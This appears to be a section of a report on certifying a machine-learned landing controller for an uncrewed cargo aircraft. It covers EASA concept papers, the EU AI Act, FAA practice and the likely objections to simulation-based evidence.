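EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. It does not say how many boxes to use or how many points each box needs. Following the MLEAP findings, it leaves the assessment to expert judgement in each case.

The cargo aircraft's ten parameters, at five levels each, give about 9.8 million boxes. If the developer spreads 1.5 billion simulated landings evenly over them, each box holds about 154. If none of those 154 landings fails, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate in that box is below about 2%, by the rule of three. If the developer instead samples conditions as often as they occur, a box whose conditions arise in one landing in 10 billion has an 86% chance of staying empty. The developer therefore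 still has to calculate a failure rate, even after filling every box.

Representativeness concerns whether conditions occur in the simulator in the same proportions as in real operation. For simple parameters, EASA mentions standard statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If a developer compares the simulator's gusts with those in 10,000 measured landings, the test at the usual 5% level rejects the simulator only if the gap exceeds about 1.4 percentage points. A simulator that produced gusts above 12 knots in one landing in 10,000, when they really occur in one in 100, could easily pass because the gap could be only about one point.

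Counting such gusts would expose that error, because the records would contain about 100 where the simulator predicts one. EASA advises applicants to set requirements for their chosen technique before using it, so that they do not later pick a test that happens to confirm the data. For a landing controller, those requirements should cover the rare conditions separately.

### Bounds on performance in service

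EASA also wants a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The classical bound, which EASA reproduces, is

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit.

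Suppose d is 3,200, about the number of parameters in the small Crazyflie network, though the real value is probably higher. With a million training examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.14, so the error rate in service could be 14 percentage points higher than in training. To reduce the bound to two in a billion, the developer would need about 4 × 10²² examples. The formula also assumes independent examples, but successive moments in one simulated landing depend heavily on each other.

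EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. For now it points to test-based bounds, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. The rule of three is a simple example. A developer who follows Issue 02 is therefore back to counting test landings, and needs the same 1.5 billion.

### Verification and the training environment

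Issue 02 contains several objectives that a simulator could help to meet. EASA expects the applicant to verify that, throughout the operational design domain, including edge and corner cases, the trained model remains stable when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. It also expects the applicant to test robustness in adverse conditions and to confirm by analysis that test cases cover every requirement.

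Conventional software is commonly required to have tests covering every requirement, but one test case could cover "land safely in gusts", a requirement that spans many scenarios. EASA leaves the applicant to set acceptable levels for measures such as robustness, and its objectives on completeness and verification contain no minimum number of scenarios or coverage percentage. The FAA's circular on automatic landing does contain numbers, but they are limits on the probability of a bad touchdown and a minimum number of flights in strong wind.

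Another objective requires the applicant to state what credit it seeks from the "training environment" and qualify that environment accordingly. In Issue 02, the phrase means the hardware and software that run the training, whereas in reinforcement learning "environment" normally means the simulated world in which the controller practises. The landing controller's developer should probably qualify both, but Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning for a later update and does not settle the question.

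Guidance on the operational design domain has a similar gap. EASA expects the list of parameters to follow from industry standards and asks subject matter experts to review the list. Werner and colleagues devised their tabular definition language because developers had no further guidance on defining the domain.

### Limits on criticality

Issue 02 excludes the most critical functions. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only where no item in the learned component is at development assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. It explains that operational experience is limited and that there are not yet ways to meet some of the demanding objectives.

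The hypothetical landing controller therefore falls outside Issue 02 for three reasons:

- It learns by reinforcement.
- It operates without human oversight, at Level 3.
- Loss of control during landing is catastrophic, which puts the controller at Level A.

A run-time monitor might solve the last problem, but it is unclear whether EASA would agree. Conventional practice can allow a lower assurance level for one part of a system when an independent part guards against its mistakes. With a Level A monitor and backup, the developer might argue for Level C for the network, a level EASA would accept. However, Issue 02 rules out any reduction for items within the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the model packaged with the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The developer could reply that the restriction does not apply because the monitor is outside that package, but would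 need an answer from EASA before designing the aircraft around this arrangement. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have proposed a certification scheme for reinforcement learning that bases its requirements on how critical the function is and how autonomous the system is. EASA already adjusts its objectives for other kinds of machine learning in a similar way. Under such a scheme, a tool that suggests a fuel-saving speed to a pilot would need much less evidence than the hypothetical landing controller, which is near the top of both scales. The scheme could help reinforcement learning enter service in modest uses, but it would not make the evidence for a landing controller easier to produce.

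### The proposed rule and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. Article 108 brings them into aviation by amending the basic EU regulation on civil aviation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The proposal consists of general specifications, which EASA will have to connect to the rules for each part of aviation.

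EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including the regulation on initial airworthiness, under which EASA approves aircraft designs, and several on unmanned aircraft. The final rules could therefore apply to the cargo aircraft, though perhaps not soon.

According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and only in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that as of September 2026 EASA had not published its responses to the comments. The second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual aviation domains, was still to come.

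EASA described proposed restrictions on AI systems in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow a system to keep learning in service. Training, validation and test data would have to represent operating conditions accurately and be independent of one another. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records.

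These terms would exclude a controller that learns in flight, like the one on the Delft Citation, but not the cargo aircraft's fixed network.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-making authority and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. The same article quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, who said that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035 and expects approvals at Level 3B in 2050. A person can still step in at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. These dates are Mitchell's reading of EASA's plans and are not binding.

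### Proposed Issue 03

Issue 03 is the first EASA concept paper to address a controller like the hypothetical one. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts, and covers advanced automation whose human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap, so any binding text on these subjects would have to come through rulemaking.

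The announcement does not set objectives for simulators. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, gives some idea of EASA's approach. According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead for bounded uncertainty within the operational design domain. The developer has to establish that scenarios, as well as data, are correct, complete and representative.

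Requiring representative scenarios for a landing controller would also mean requiring accurate exposure rates. Simulator fidelity would need a separate objective.

The essay also describes a "net safety benefit" credit. Safety assessments normally consider what happens when a system fails but not the accidents it prevents. EASA would let an applicant reduce the required assurance level by one if the applicant shows that the AI system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

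This is a secondary account of a draft, and the final wording may differ. As described, the credit would not help the cargo aircraft. Its network can cause a loss of control, which is catastrophic, so the reduction would not apply and the whole network would stay at Level A. If the network's worst failure were touching down off the runway, which is hazardous, the one-level reduction would bring it from Level B to Level C.

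For a less critical function, simulation could be central to claiming the credit. The applicant would have to compare accidents with and without the system, much as the collision-avoidance studies did. The comparison would be open to the same problems as other relative claims, including simulator errors that favour the learned system over the conventional one.

The AI Act's requirement for human oversight is a separate problem for an aircraft with no pilot. According to mefby, EASA proposes that either a remote person could intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" could replace the human overseer. The remote person would often be too slow for a landing that takes 45 seconds. A run-time monitor seems a natural starting point for the independent system, though EASA may expect more than a comparison of a few values with limits.

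### The United States

The FAA has no general rule on machine learning. When an applicant proposes a feature that existing rules or accepted methods do not fully address, FAA staff usually write an issue paper. It records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and eventually the resolution they agree on. If the rules are inadequate, the FAA can also issue special conditions, as it proposed for Embraer's automatic take-off system.

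Issue papers let the FAA judge each design on its merits, but they make poor precedents because they usually contain confidential company information. The next applicant cannot look up how many simulated flights the FAA accepted or how it judged the simulator, and so has to negotiate largely from scratch.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance creates no requirements. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Its direction is similar to EASA's. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from 2026, still describes both regulators as developing guidance. The article adds that engineers will have to establish a model's limits and show how it behaves with equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, because high average accuracy is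 not enough.

American applicants can also draw on research that has no official force. Durand and colleagues developed their framework at Xwing, a company that was converting cargo aircraft to fly without a pilot on board. The framework estimates a network's failure probability, which gives an applicant something specific to propose in an issue paper. An applicant who organises the argument around the Overarching Properties could use that estimate as evidence for the correctness property.

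The FAA's most specific text on simulated flight is still its circular on automatic landing. The circular concerns how well the system lands, so a developer could apply its conditions to a learned controller almost unchanged. After meeting them, the developer would still need to get the software approved, without the route that DO-178C provides for hand-written code.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

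Regulators in both regions rely on industry committees to write the detailed methods. SAE and EUROCAE, which write many aviation standards, formed a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) to write one for machine learning. In March 2024, EASA said the standard was still in development. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* listed the committee among EASA's partners in November 2025.

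Issue 02 depends on the standard in several places. For example, EASA expects the standard to refine the data quality requirements and may use it to complete the acceptable ways of meeting other objectives. Without the standard, an applicant has to justify each choice individually.

It may also be of limited use for flight control at first. Waller's list of concrete AI applications in aviation includes no learned flight controller and consists mostly of systems that process images or support decisions, such as detectors for other aircraft, runways or obstacles on a delivery pad. The aircraft examples in Issue 02 are similar, with a visual landing guidance system, a radio frequency suggestion tool and an automatic taxi system.

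Suppose that the invented aircraft's developer applies for approval anyway. A certification engineer would probably raise the following objections to the simulation evidence.

### "Nobody has agreed how many scenarios are enough"

The objection is correct, since neither EASA's concept paper nor the FAA's circular gives a minimum number of scenarios for a learned controller. The developer can reply that a fixed number would make little sense, because ten thousand scenarios might be plenty for a system that suggests radio frequencies and far too few for one that lands an aircraft.

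The developer should instead derive the number of test landings from the safety target and record the derivation before testing starts. A limit of two losses of control per billion landings requires 1.5 billion test landings without a loss of control, or fewer if a run-time monitor is credited with part of the required safety. The developer would separately report which combinations of conditions the tests included, using boxes and intervals that the regulator approved in advance.

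This answers the complaint about the number well, but the engineer can still question the exposure rates, the independence of the runs and the assumption that no important scenario class is missing. Agreeing on these inputs early is more useful than simulating another billion landings.

### "The simulator is not qualified"

A simulator used for certification needs evidence of its own. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning applies to a flight simulator, even if it contains no AI.

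Errors in the training simulator may produce a bad controller, but later tests outside that simulator have a chance to catch it. There is no comparable check on the simulator that supplies the final failure rate, because no one can verify a claim of two in a billion by flying.

The developer can therefore reply by limiting the credit. Two simulators would serve different purposes, and the safety case would state what each result supports:

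| Use of the simulator | Independent check on its results | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training the controller | Tests in a separate simulator and in flight | Modest |
| Finding hazardous scenarios | Engineers examine each failure | Modest, though a missed hazard remains possible |
| Comparing touchdowns in ordinary wind | Flight recordings | Substantial, but achievable |
| Estimating a rate of two in a billion | None for the rarest events | The strictest |

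The FAA's credit for simulated automatic landings is a precedent for the comparison in ordinary wind, but a much weaker one for the rate of two in a billion.

### "You chose your own test scenarios"

A developer who writes the scenarios knows which ones the controller handles well and may unintentionally leave out a difficult one. Issue 02 addresses this by requiring independent data sets, with stricter independence for more critical applications. That works for photographs, but in a simulator the developer could meet the literal requirement just by changing the random seed, since any new seed produces a landing that shares no data point with the training set. Both sets would still come from the same scenario generator and have the same omissions.

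For reinforcement learning, both the people who write the scenario generator and the sources they use have to be independent. A separate team could write it from accident reports, flight logs and the hazard analysis, as the independent group did with its verification plan in the AMLAS-RL study. That team should also be able to reject the developer's list of parameters.

The developer could go further and give the regulator access to the simulator. EASA suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly, what needs independent assessment, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Suppose the regulator's engineers write 1,000 scenarios of their own. If the controller fails in 1% of scenarios like those, the chance that all 1,000 pass is only about one in 23,000. The check would be very good at exposing types of scenario the developer neglected, but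 it could not confirm the failure rate, because 1,000 clean runs only show that the rate is below 0.3%.

The regulator would have to keep its scenarios secret, or draw new ones each time.

### "You will retrain it after approval"

Developers routinely improve software after it enters service, and doing so could change a network throughout. The proposed European framework partly answers this objection. EASA told Halldale that learning would take place offline and that the developer would introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change process. Issue 02 adds that changing the data or the training after poor test results may invalidate the test set.

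The developer of the cargo aircraft can reply that the approved network stays frozen, and that any new version counts as a design change that needs its own evidence. Repeating the simulated campaign on new scenarios takes only about 17 days on 1,000 processors, but repeating some of the flight comparisons is expensive.

Shadow running could reduce that cost. The new version would run alongside the approved one, and engineers would examine each case in which their commands differ. mefby reports that Issue 03 allows for service experience from "shadow operations". A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would provide about 4,000 comparisons a day, many more than a test programme could. Shadow running does not test the new version in closed loop, so a certification engineer could reasonably accept it as a reason to require fewer new test flights, but still require some.
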